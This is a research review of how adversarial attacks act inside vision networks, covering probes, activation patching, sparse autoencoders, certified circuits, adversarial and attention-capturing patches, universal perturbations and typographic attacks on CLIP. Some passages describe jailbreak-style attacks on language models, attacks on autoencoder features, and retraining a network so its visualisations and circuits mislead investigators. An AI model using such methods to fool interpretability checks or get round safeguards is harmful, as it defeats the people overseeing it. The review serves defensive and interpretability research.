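Another way to look for units that carry the damage is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a layer's activations. A probe might use channel 40 to predict whether an image is fuzzy, or a whole layer to predict whether the image has been attacked.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* bases its warning that a network need not use such information on experiments with a vision transformer that counts black shapes on an empty grid. Huang and Chang made pairs of images, such as one with two objects and a copy with one of them removed. They patched activations between the two images' runs at each of the twelve layers and separately trained probes to read the count.

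| Activations | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches containing an object | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Patches containing an object | Final | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Class token | Middle | Yes, about 90% | No |
| Class token | Final | Yes | Yes |

The first row shows the strangest result. For an object that appeared in both images, Huang and Chang copied its middle-layer activations from the two-object run to the same place in the one-object run. The patch looked identical in both images, yet the network's answer changed from one to two. So the patch carried information about the total count that the probe could barely detect. In images with three or four objects, patching usually raised the count without restoring the correct total, so the signal seems to be rough.

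They checked twenty pairs and found the same general pattern. They tentatively suggest that attention gathers the count from the object patches in the middle layers and writes it to the class token, after which the object patches no longer matter. Later layers may then write the count into the class token again, which would explain why patching that token halfway through the network has no lasting effect in the third row, even though the network normally uses it.

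None of these images were adversarial, but the same lesson applies to adversarial ones. *A Few Large Shifts* uses the jumps between layers to detect attacks, and such a detector can work well even if the jumps play no part in the error. In the lemon example, a perfect probe for fuzz in channel 40 would be a good reason to patch the channel, but we would still need to patch it to learn whether it contributes to the error.

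### How little patching researchers have done on attacked images

Few studies patch activations between a clean image and an adversarially perturbed copy. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that most patching work uses text-only language models or simple factual tasks. Recent work on images mostly uses other kinds of corruption. The counting study removed objects, and *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* added enough random noise to every piece of visual input to reduce accuracy to chance. A component that restores accuracy under heavy noise may not be one that an attack exploits.

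Some related studies do involve attacks. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examined the attention heads (the parallel units that move information between patches) in the first layer of FARE, a robust version of the image-and-text model CLIP. It measured each head's contribution using Shapley values, which average that contribution over many combinations of the other heads. Most heads helped against adversarial examples, and only a small minority did slight harm. The most helpful ones attended mainly to blank white regions. The study located robustness rather than damage, and the robustness wasn't confined to a few units. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits with provable guarantees under perturbation, and *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) traces connections instead of neurons, because a list of neurons doesn't show how information travels between them.

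The clearest case of a few units carrying the damage comes from a different kind of attack. In a typographic attack, somebody writes a misleading word on or near an object, and CLIP labels the object with that word. *Dyslexify* (2025) traced this error to a small number of attention heads in the later layers. Switching them off made CLIP much more robust to such attacks without retraining. This concentration makes sense, since reading is a distinct skill and could easily have its own heads. A PGD perturbation can use whatever the network is sensitive to, so there is less reason to expect it to pass through one specialised group. *Dyslexify* reports no adaptive attack, on the grounds that an attacker can't use gradients to choose a written word, but it acknowledges that somebody might craft images that draw more attention from those same heads.

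## Whether the tools for explaining networks still work on adversarial inputs

In the lemon example, the investigator labelled channel 40 "fuzz" because ordinary photographs of fuzzy things activate it most strongly. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuit analysis are more refined, but they also depend on ordinary data. An SAE learns its features from a network's activations on ordinary inputs, and researchers usually find a circuit by checking which components the network needs for a sample of ordinary inputs. An attack can produce activations that ordinary inputs don't.

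Sceptics therefore suspect that on attacked inputs the tools' output mostly reflects their own errors. If an SAE lists forty extra features for the attacked lemon, the network may represent forty extra things, or the SAE may have no good description of the new activations and approximate them with forty features that don't belong there. Defenders think an investigator can check for this by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them and seeing whether the network still makes its mistake.

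### How an SAE learns its features

To train an SAE, researchers run many ordinary inputs through the network and record one layer's activation vector $h$ each time. An encoder turns $h$ into a list $z$ of feature strengths, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $h$. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use the standard form

$$z=\max(0,\,Wh+b),\qquad \hat h=Dz .$$

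Each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature, with length 1. There are many more features than dimensions, so countless combinations of them could reproduce $h$. Training has to favour short descriptions, which it does by lowering

$$\|h-Dz\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features for each input. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses this top-k rule in an SAE meant to flag unfamiliar inputs.

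The loss is computed only on the training data, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that this guarantees nothing about how the features behave on other data. The loss also does not depend on the network's output, so an SAE can omit a small part of $h$ that strongly affects later layers.

Suppose an attack adds a vector of length 1 to the activations, and that this vector has an overlap of 0.6 with the direction for fuzz. The rest of it points where the SAE has no feature. The SAE then reports 0.6 of fuzz and omits a remainder of length 0.8. If the later layers respond to the remainder, the investigator will blame fuzz for an error that it didn't cause. (These numbers are invented.)

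### Familiar features in unfamiliar combinations

An SAE can fail even if it has a direction for everything that the attack activates. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example with three features. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. Even SAEs that were trained on the correct feature strengths failed to reconstruct inputs with features 1 and 3. Sparse coding, which runs a new search on each input to find a few features that reproduce it, recovered all of them.

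An attack might do something close to this, since Stevinson and colleagues expect adversarial perturbations to activate features in combinations that natural data never produce. The toy example suggests keeping the SAE's directions for attacked images but replacing its encoder with a search, though this wouldn't help if the SAE is missing a direction.

Suresh and colleagues use the misfit as a measurement. They expect an unfamiliar input to activate more features, or to raise the reconstruction error, or both, and they combine the two in one score:

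$$F(h)=\frac{\|h-Dz\|^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median error on the training data, and $p_i$ is the fraction of that data on which feature $i$ is active. A feature active on a tenth of the data adds 2.2 times its strength to the score, and one active on a thousandth adds 6.9 times its strength.

Suresh and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model trained only on stories without typos. When they put a typo in every word, the number of active features in the sixth layer rose by nearly 30%. They interpret this as the model inferring spurious concepts, but we can't tell from the count alone whether the extra features come from the model or from the SAE fitting an unusual vector. A high score is a good warning that a description may be unreliable, and it would be worth computing the score before interpreting the rise in active features that Gorton and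 Lewis found under PGD.

SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights also learn different features. Suresh and colleagues avoid this problem by relying on the space that all the features span together, which stays much the same across runs. That doesn't help an investigator who wants to name the individual feature behind an error.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers built on SAE features did better on unfamiliar data than those built on the original activations. But those data weren't adversarial, and the paper suggests that training the SAEs on ImageNet may have made the classes easier to fit.

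### Two checks on a vision transformer

Stevinson and colleagues ran the defenders' test on the image half of CLIP in an appendix to their work on interference. This half is a twelve-layer vision transformer that classifies about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on ImageNet's labels. They used publicly available SAEs, which turn 768 activations into 49,152 features, or 64 per dimension. They attacked photographs with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.02, about 5/255, and collected 10,000 pairs of original and successfully attacked images.

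Before comparing features, they replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. If the SAE is usable, the network should still give the right answers on clean images. The attack should also still succeed, because otherwise the reconstruction has removed what the investigator wants to study.

| Layer replaced by the SAE's reconstruction | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on images with random noise | Accuracy on attacked images |
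|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| 2 | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 98% | 1% |
| 8 | 99% | 98% | 1% |
| 11 | 86% | 85% | 11% |

The SAEs in layers 2, 5 and 8 pass both checks easily. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic version of the sceptics' view, that an SAE trained on ordinary photographs loses whatever makes an attack work.

In layer 11, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) restored the right answer for 11% of the attacked images, and Stevinson and colleagues suggest that it may filter out some adversarial noise. But it also turned right answers wrong for 14% of the clean images. Any error as large as the SAE's might move some images across a class boundary, correcting some answers and spoiling others. Adding random errors of the same size would show whether the SAE is actually filtering out adversarial noise.

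The attack check is limited because it counts only right answers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a badly reconstructed image of a lemon would probably get a wrong label too. An SAE that handled clean images well but garbled attacked ones would therefore pass. A stricter check would require the reconstruction to produce the same wrong label as the attack, with similar logits for the classes involved.

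It also matters which part of the layer the SAE rewrites. Some of the study's SAEs cover the class token and others cover the image patches, but the appendix doesn't specify which kind this test used. If an SAE rewrote only the class token in layer 2, the attack could still reach the output through the untouched patches, so passing the test would mean very little.

Stevinson and colleagues then compared the features of clean, attacked and noisy images at several layers. They plotted how many features were active, how strongly, and how much the sets of active features overlapped, using both a high and a low threshold for counting a feature as active. They call these comparisons preliminary and draw no conclusion from them. So their work supports using SAEs on attacked images, at least before the last layer, but they don't identify any feature that causes an error.

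Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't settle what the features mean, because labels like "fuzz" still come from ordinary photographs.

### When the attack is aimed at the SAE

The attacks on CLIP targeted the network's answer, and any effect on the SAE was incidental. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked the SAE itself. Working with language models, they changed a single token (a word or part of a word) and compared the lists of the most active features before and after the change.

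Changing one token was often enough to alter the list of active features. In a model with 9 billion parameters, a chosen change left only 20 to 30% of the original list in place and nearly doubled the overlap with the list for an unrelated sentence. Li and colleagues could usually switch individual features on or off, but they couldn't activate those that had been least active on the original text, probably because many of them never respond to anything.

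They argue that the fault lies in the SAE, not the language model. For each set of texts, they trained a probe on the model's own activations to detect one broad property, such as whether a headline concerned business. The attacks raised the rate at which the probes missed the property by at most 4.5 percentage points, and usually by almost nothing.

This control is less conclusive than the paper suggests, because a probe for "business" may keep working while hundreds of other features really change. Replacing one token of a short headline with an unrelated one changes the headline's content, and an accurate SAE should reflect that.

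Their test with synonyms is a better comparison, because replacing one word with a synonym should barely affect the meaning. The replacement still changed about 30% of the list, but it didn't switch any of the selected single features on or off. Anyone comparing whole lists of features for clean and attacked inputs should therefore expect harmless changes to alter a good deal of the list, and needs a control like the noisy images in the CLIP experiment. Li and colleagues say their results are not a verdict against SAEs, and they hope better methods will separate the reliable signals from the rest.

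Together, the two studies suggest that SAEs are safer for explaining attacks on a classifier than for guarding against an attacker who knows about the SAE. When the SAE isn't part of PGD's target, PGD doesn't optimize the perturbation to evade it.

### SAEs as part of the network

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) tested SAEs as a defence. They inserted already trained SAEs into language models, so that later layers received only the SAE's reconstruction, and then ran attacks meant to make the models comply with harmful requests. The SAEs reduced the attacks' success rate, in the best case by a factor of five.

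Attacks made for the original model worked less often on the altered model when the SAE could use fewer features at a time. Inserting the SAE in early or middle layers helped most, and late layers helped least. But early insertion could change how the model behaved when it wasn't under attack, so the researchers prefer the middle layers.

These patterns are the opposite of those in CLIP, where the SAE undid almost no attacks in layers 2 to 8 and more in layer 11. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why. But for language models, the result leaves defenders of SAEs with an awkward trade-off, because an SAE that blocks an attack can't show how the attack works.

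The researchers believe the SAE produces a cleaner representation with fewer directions for an attacker to exploit. They deny that it merely masks gradients, which would make the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the weakness. Gradients can pass through the SAE, and an attack that doesn't use gradients also succeeded less often.

Their own analysis of the attacks is at least as consistent with the less favourable explanation, that the SAE makes the attack harder to optimise. With the SAE in place, gradients pointed in nearly the same direction from one step to the next, progress was slow, and the search ended further from its goal. A gradient can pass through a layer and still guide an attack poorly, as with the channel-suppressing module that Yan and colleagues broke by changing the attack's target.

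Saiyed and colleagues also gave the attacks a larger search budget and report that the defence held. But those attacks were made for the original model, not the defended one, so the extra search may not have helped them much. The tests of sparsity and depth also used transferred attacks. They show that an attack fitted to one network often fails on an altered copy, which was also the most likely weakness in the damping experiment of Islam and colleagues.

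The most direct evidence for the representational account is that attacks made for different models activated overlapping sets of SAE features, with about four times as much overlap as for random text. This suggests that the attacks have something in common, but not that the SAE removes it. One could test for removal by checking whether the SAE's reconstruction moves an attacked prompt's activations back towards those of the original prompt more than a random error of the same size would.

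### Changing the network to mislead the investigator

A channel's feature visualisations are the images that activate it most, either real photographs or synthetic images that an optimiser builds for this purpose. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, showed that someone with access to the weights can change both kinds at once, whereas earlier manipulations had changed only one.

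They retrained a trained network with a two-part loss. One part kept the network's outputs close to the original's, and the other made every channel in a layer respond very strongly to images near a chosen target image. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, nearly all the synthetic pictures turned into the same pattern, and the photographs that most activated each channel also changed. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 56.5% to 56.0%.

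The channels in that layer still ranked ordinary images in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.75. So a channel's strongest responses can be a poor guide to how it responds to other images. In the preceding layer, the correlation was −0.28. The channels there may really have changed function, in which case the new visualisations weren't misleading.

Circuits were harder to manipulate. Nanfack and colleagues found them by pruning the network to keep the filters whose weights most affect a chosen channel. In the example they drew, the circuit for a manipulated channel kept at least half of its main channels in each earlier layer. Heavier pruning also removed almost all of the manipulation from the channel's synthetic picture. They infer that the first manipulation had changed the network only slightly.

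A second manipulation attacked the circuits directly by adding a penalty that pushed the most important filters down the ranking while preserving the channel at the end of the circuit. The new rankings were mostly unrelated to the old ones, yet the network stayed about as accurate, and the new circuits looked just as plausible to a person. The manipulation worked on one circuit at a time, but was less successful on several at once unless the network lost accuracy.

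Nanfack and colleagues conclude that circuits are neither unique nor stable. But retraining may have moved the computation to other filters, and the method may have correctly detected this change. Switching off the old and new filters separately would help test this.

A PGD attack doesn't change the weights, so none of this happens in the lemon example. But if a channel's top photographs can change while its other responses stay roughly the same, those photographs are weak evidence of what the channel represents in an attacked image, where the channel may be active for unusual reasons.

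### Circuits that hold over a whole region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan give the sceptics a much stricter answer in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They prove that a circuit found on ordinary images still describes the network on every perturbed image within a given distance of the originals.

Let $f_G$ be the network and $f_C$ the circuit, which is the same network with all the other components set to fixed values, usually zero. For an image $x$ with true class $y$, the certificate guarantees that

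$$\big|f_G(z)_y-f_C(z)_y\big|\le\tau\quad\text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The logit of the true class may therefore differ between circuit and network by at most $\tau$ anywhere in the region.

Testing a proposed circuit at a single input isn't enough to show that it matches the full network at nearby inputs. Suppose the network computes $x+\max(0,x-0.5)$ from one number $x$, and the circuit keeps only the first term. At $x=0.5$ both output 0.5. At $x=0.6$ the network outputs 0.7 and the circuit 0.6, because a unit whose output was zero at the original input is now active. With a tolerance of 0.05, the circuit passes a test at 0.5 but fails one that covers the whole region from 0.4 to 0.6.

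A verifier can establish such facts without trying every input. For $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6, the quantity $x-0.5$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the missing term lies between 0 and 0.1. This makes a tolerance of 0.2 safe throughout the region. Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one large network with a shared input, then use a standard verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. In deep networks the bounds become loose, so the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one.

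The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through its components from the last layer to the first, removing each one if the rest still meets the criterion. One version of the search checked the criterion only on three sample images of the same class, and the other certified it over the regions around those images. Each row of the table gives average sizes for about a hundred circuits.

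| Images | Whole network | Sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Certified circuit | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runways | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

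(The paper gives the digit network 31 neurons, but its three layers have 13, 11 and 10.)

The fourth column is the best quantitative support for the sceptics so far. More than half the circuits that matched the network on ordinary images failed to match it on some nearby image. However, the worst disagreement needn't occur at an adversarial example, because the verifier looks for any image on which the circuit and the network differ, including images that the network classifies correctly.

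Certified circuits were only slightly larger on average, so the repair seems to add few components. Size doesn't distinguish the two kinds of circuit. For one roundabout sign, the sampled circuit failed even though it had 35 filters, compared with 26 in the certified one.

Another concern is that setting the units outside the circuit to zero may create a state that no image produces. Hadad and colleagues can also certify a circuit against every value that those units take on images in a region. On CIFAR-10, only 46.4% of circuits found with zeros met this standard, and only 33.3% of those found with average values. But the certified circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, at a much tighter tolerance than before, and a circuit that includes so much of the network explains very little.

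Removing components one at a time can also leave useless ones behind. Suppose a network outputs $v_1-v_2+v_3$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both $\max(0,x)$ and $v_3$ is $x$. The first two cancel, so $v_3$ is enough. But removing $v_1$ or $v_2$ alone changes the output, so the search keeps both. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components never makes a valid circuit invalid. They also prove that certifying the inputs and the outside values together guarantees this condition under certain assumptions.

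*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee with a similar name. It repeats circuit discovery on randomly altered versions of the dataset and certifies that the choice of components would not change under a limited number of edits to the dataset. This addresses the problem that a circuit can depend on which examples the investigator picked. It doesn't guarantee that a circuit matches the network on a perturbed image.

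### The bird and the extra filter

Hadad and colleagues compared the sampled and certified circuits for one CIFAR-10 picture of a bird. The perturbation was limited to 0.015, or about 4/255, and much of it fell in the lower part of the picture, beneath the bird. In the first layer, the certified circuit had the same three filters as the sampled circuit, plus one more.

On the perturbed image, the three shared filters responded to parts of the bird's outline but gave negative or near-zero values in the lower part. The extra filter gave strongly positive values there. The researchers suggest that this filter may stabilise the signal where the perturbation is concentrated.

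This appealing explanation rests on one picture, which shows the filters' responses only to the perturbed image. The extra filter may therefore respond to the background beneath the bird even without the perturbation. The search did provide a kind of intervention, since it kept the filter only after failing to certify the circuit without it. But a verifier can fail because it runs out of time. Even if the circuit does fail without the filter, that shows only that it needs the filter for some input in the region, which may not be this perturbed image.

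### Does a certificate explain an error?

A certified circuit is "robust" in the sense that it keeps matching the network. If the network makes a mistake within the region, the circuit should make the same mistake, so the certificate could in principle help explain it.

In practice the tolerance is too loose. On CIFAR-10 it was 2.0. In the invented patching example, the attack lowered the "lemon" logit from 8.0 to 4.0 and raised the "tennis ball" logit from 3.0 to 9.0. A circuit that gave "lemon" 6.0 on both images would satisfy the certificate, even though it shows no effect of the attack. The certificate also doesn't cover the logit for the wrong class, "tennis ball", so the circuit could miss its rise entirely.

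Hadad and colleagues tried two other criteria on the digit network. One limits the difference between the circuit and the network in every logit, including the wrong class's. Even with the limit set at 4.0, the certified circuits needed 28 of the 34 neurons. The other requires both the network and the circuit to give the true class a higher logit than its main rival throughout the region. When this criterion is met, the network never mistakes the true class for that rival in the region, so the circuit can't be used to explain such an error.

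Network size is the other obstacle. Each verifier query could run for up to 45 seconds, and the largest network had 72 filters, whereas the last stage of a ResNet-50 alone outputs 2,048 channels. Raising the perturbation limit for digits from 0.01 to 0.05 also increased the average certified circuit from 16 neurons to 29. Coppola and Lee attacked digits with a limit of 0.30, six times the higher of those two. Hadad and colleagues expect verifiers to keep improving, but a faster verifier won't help if the smallest valid circuit is most of the network.

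A certificate designed for explanation would instead cover the lead of "lemon" over "tennis ball", with a tolerance well below the change that the attack causes, and only for images on the straight line between the clean and the attacked photograph. Those images are a far smaller set than the full region, so the circuit might stay small. The investigator could then patch the circuit's components one by one, knowing that nothing important lies outside it.

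## Whether all attacks act in the same way inside a network

Most of the evidence so far comes from PGD perturbations, each made for a single image, and an explanation of PGD may not apply to other attacks. Kotyan and Vargas believe that each attack has its own strategy, because PGD and the pixel attack changed their maps so differently. The growth, feature and interference views instead each propose a single mechanism that could underlie many attacks.

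These positions predict different results from repairing a network. Suppose an investigator gets a network to label the lemon "tennis ball" separately with a PGD perturbation, a printed sticker in a corner of the photograph, and a note on the lemon that reads "tennis ball". If each attack works through a different mechanism, restoring the channels that carry the PGD error should do little to correct the errors caused by the sticker or the note. If all three attacks share one mechanism, removing it should weaken them all.

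Comparing pictures of the effects can't settle this. The same weakness can look different under different limits on the attack, because an attacker who may change only one pixel has to exploit it differently from one who may change every pixel slightly. Similar effects near the output also prove little, because all three attacks have to raise the score for "tennis ball". The comparisons already described gave mixed results. Mikriukov and colleagues found similar directions across three gradient-based attacks, but Gorton and Lewis found that PGD nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage, while FGSM barely changed it.

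### Patches chosen by hand

An adversarial patch replaces a small region of the image. The pixels inside it can take any value, so people can usually see the patch, and an attacker can print it as a sticker. Attackers normally compute patches with gradients. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) instead chose some by hand after studying what the network had learned.

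Their activation atlas is a map of what a layer commonly represents. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1, a convolutional network, and recorded one layer's activation vector at one random position in each. They arranged these vectors on a plane so that similar ones were close together, divided the plane into a grid, and averaged the vectors in each cell. For each average, they used an optimiser to produce an image that causes roughly those activations in the network. Finally, they estimated which classes each cell supports by multiplying activations by gradients, much as Grad-CAM does.

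One cell that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The network apparently used the same detector for stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". They call such detectors multi-use features. In tests on 1,000 photographs with ten patches of each type, the patches produced the intended class about 40% of the time, or 50% if the researchers could pick the best corner and size.

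The researchers predicted these attacks from the network's internals before trying them, a standard that most explanations of PGD don't meet. But the patches don't all exploit the same weakness. Adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan could make the network label it a "wok", probably because more woks than frying pans came with noodles in the training photographs. Noodles are therefore a real clue, as in the feature view, whereas a baseball only resembles part of a shark and isn't evidence of one.

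Carter and colleagues acknowledge that patches computed with gradients work far more reliably. These patches may also work differently, but an atlas is poorly suited to testing this because it contains only activations from ordinary photographs. It has no cell for an unusual combination of activations that such a patch might produce.

### Patches that capture attention

The vectors that a vision transformer keeps for the squares of an image are called tokens, and they exchange information in attention layers. Each token $i$ has a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all calculated from its vector. The layer compares the token's query with every key and gives the token a weighted average of the values:

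$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of a key. An attacker who controls one square can change its value, which is the information it passes on, or its key, which determines how much weight it gets.

Raising one key's score can shift almost all the attention weight to its token. A standard transformer has 197 tokens for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. If all the keys match a query equally well, each token gets a weight of about 0.5%. If one key's score then rises by 10, its token gets 99.1% and the other 196 share the rest.

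*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains how one key can attract almost every query. The queries in a trained transformer often lie close together, some distance from the keys, so moving a single key into the cluster of queries makes it the best match for most of them. Training also makes the comparison between queries and keys very sensitive. In the first layer of ViT-B, the largest singular value of the matrix that compares them rose from 0.8 before training to 61 after.

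They argue that ordinary gradient attacks mostly miss this weakness. When attention weights are close to 0 or 1, small changes to the scores barely affect them, so the gradient through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. They therefore added a term to the attack's loss that directly rewards a high score between the patch's key and the class token's query. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a 16 × 16 pixel patch, 0.5% of the image, in the top left corner. DeiT-B is an improved version of ViT-B. In attacks with momentum, each step carries over part of the previous one.

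| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 85.0% | 82.0% |
| PGD | 55.1% | 13.5% | 36.0% |
| PGD with attention term | – | 2.6% | 33.7% |
| PGD with momentum | 49.0% | 3.1% | 16.8% |
| PGD with momentum and attention term | – | 0.1% | 13.1% |

The attention term helped the attack, but momentum alone helped almost as much against ViT-B and far more against DeiT-B. The ordinary attack was evidently weak partly because it was poorly optimised. It is also unclear whether ordinary patches leave attention unchanged. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) found that a conventional attack also drew attention to the patch. The finished patch can draw attention even if the gradient is small at the start of the attack.

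An experiment on DETR, a network that locates and labels the objects in a scene, is better evidence that capturing attention can cause errors. Lovisotto and colleagues optimised a corner patch only to attract queries in the first attention layer of DETR's transformer, without using the loss on the network's output. In one version of DETR, this patch cut the standard detection score from 54.4 to 2.1, while a patch optimised on the output cut it only to 31.8. The attention-only patch did no better than the ordinary one in three of the twelve settings, but where it worked, the network missed objects far from the patch. Vargas and Su had proposed that this kind of distraction explains one-pixel attacks, and Lovisotto and colleagues produced it deliberately.

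The 2021 study also intervened on the suspected cause by smoothing the attention weights so that no single token could easily dominate. This made transformers more robust to patches, which supports the study's claim that attention makes them vulnerable, and it rarely reduced clean accuracy. But even patches don't all need the same mechanism. ResNet-50 has no attention layers of this kind, and a patch covering 0.5% of the image still cut its accuracy from 80.6% to 49.0%.

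### One perturbation for most images

A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a network on most images. The attacker adds the same $\delta$ to every image and lowers the average loss for the target class $t$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,t)\big].$$

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) asked which part of an attacked image determines the network's response. They ran the image alone, the perturbation alone, and their sum through the network, and recorded all 1,000 logits each time. They calculated how strongly the logits for the sum correlated with those for each part.

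The first test added together pairs of ordinary photographs. In one case, the sum's correlations with the two photographs were 0.88 and 0.19, and the network gave the sum the same label as the photograph with the higher correlation, "wood rabbit". Across 1,000 pairs, 445 sums kept the label of one of their photographs, and in 96% of those cases it was the photograph with the higher correlation.

When Zhang and colleagues added a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" to a photograph, the logits for the attacked image correlated strongly with those for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the photograph. They conclude that the network treats the perturbation as the signal and the image as noise. With a PGD perturbation made for one image, however, the logits for the attacked image still resembled those for the photograph and correlated only weakly with those for the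 perturbation alone, although the network misclassified the attacked image. They infer that this perturbation forms features of the target class only in combination with its image.

If images are just noise, it shouldn't matter which ones the attacker uses to compute a universal perturbation. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the ImageNet training photographs with photographs from other collections, and the perturbations worked almost as well. Those made from one collection, with a limit of 10/255, fooled VGG-16 on 92.2% of ImageNet test images on average. The original 2017 method reached only 78.3%, even with the training photographs. However, plain white images and random noise worked less well than photographs, so the photographs must contribute something that noise doesn't.

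The sea-lion pattern is also specific to the network. A perturbation made for VGG-19 caused VGG-16, which has nearly the same design, to classify 44.5% of images as sea lions. The three networks with other designs each classified at most 0.02% of images as sea lions.

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) makes the fairest comparison of universal and single-image perturbations. It used the same ResNet-18, ten broad ImageNet classes, size limit and attack method (PGD) for both. The only intended difference was whether a perturbation had to work on many images or just one.

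When researchers cut universal perturbations into pieces, the pieces that worked best tended to look like part of the target class, such as a bird. Universal perturbations still had some effect after being shifted across the image, while ordinary ones did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

Park and colleagues then repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. A new network trained on images with ordinary perturbations, labelled with their target classes, reached 74.5% accuracy on clean photographs. A network trained the same way on images with universal perturbations reached only 23.2%, where chance is 10%. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks.

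A repeated pattern is easy to memorise, which could explain some of this gap. But accuracy had already dropped to 57.1% when each perturbation had to work on two images, and to 34.3% with sixteen, while recognisable shapes became obvious only at about 64 images or more. Whether a perturbation looks like a bird is therefore a rather different property from whether it teaches a network about birds.

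Park and colleagues use "feature" in a different sense from Zhang and colleagues, who say that universal perturbations contain features and ordinary ones resemble noise. Zhang and colleagues test whether the attacked network recognises the perturbation without the image, while Park and colleagues test whether another network can learn something useful from it. Their results can therefore both be right, even though they seem to conflict. A universal perturbation can be a strong signal to one network even if another learns very little from it, and the reverse can be true of an ordinary perturbation.

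### Words that override objects

OpenAI's CLIP learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions, and in the process it learned to read. A typographic attack can therefore make it name a word written in the picture instead of the object. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) gives a likely reason why this works. Many units in CLIP's last convolutional layer respond to a subject in any form. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another, which OpenAI calls a finance neuron, responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs.

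Goh and colleagues chose some attack words by checking what text such units respond to, and others by trying short class names. They wrote the word in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and used CLIP's activations to classify the altered photographs.

| Text added | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
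| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Like the baseball patch, some of these attacks came from knowing what units respond to. They don't need gradients, and a handwritten label can be enough. The feature they exploit, written text, is also robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, since a faint change to the pixels won't turn "trash" into another word. Reading text is useful too, because it often describes what a photograph shows. But CLIP gives the word too much weight when it doesn't match the object.

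Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tried to remove the effect. They trained an SAE on the last layer of CLIP's vision transformer and compared its features on ImageNet photographs with and without added words. They selected the features that were much more active when words were present, plus others with similar directions, for a total of 495 of the SAE's 49,152 features (about 1%). They then set these features to zero whenever the network ran.

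The table gives accuracy on three sets of photographs with misleading words. Defense-Prefix is an earlier method that adds a learned token before each class name and leaves the image side unchanged.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| 495 features set to zero | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Setting the features to zero lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. This is evidence that a small set of features causes part of the effect, and it fits *Dyslexify*'s finding that a few attention heads are responsible. But the gains were very uneven, at 6, 4 and 25 points. A comparison with 495 random features, like the random controls that Joseph and colleagues ran on two other tasks, would help confirm that the choice of features matters.

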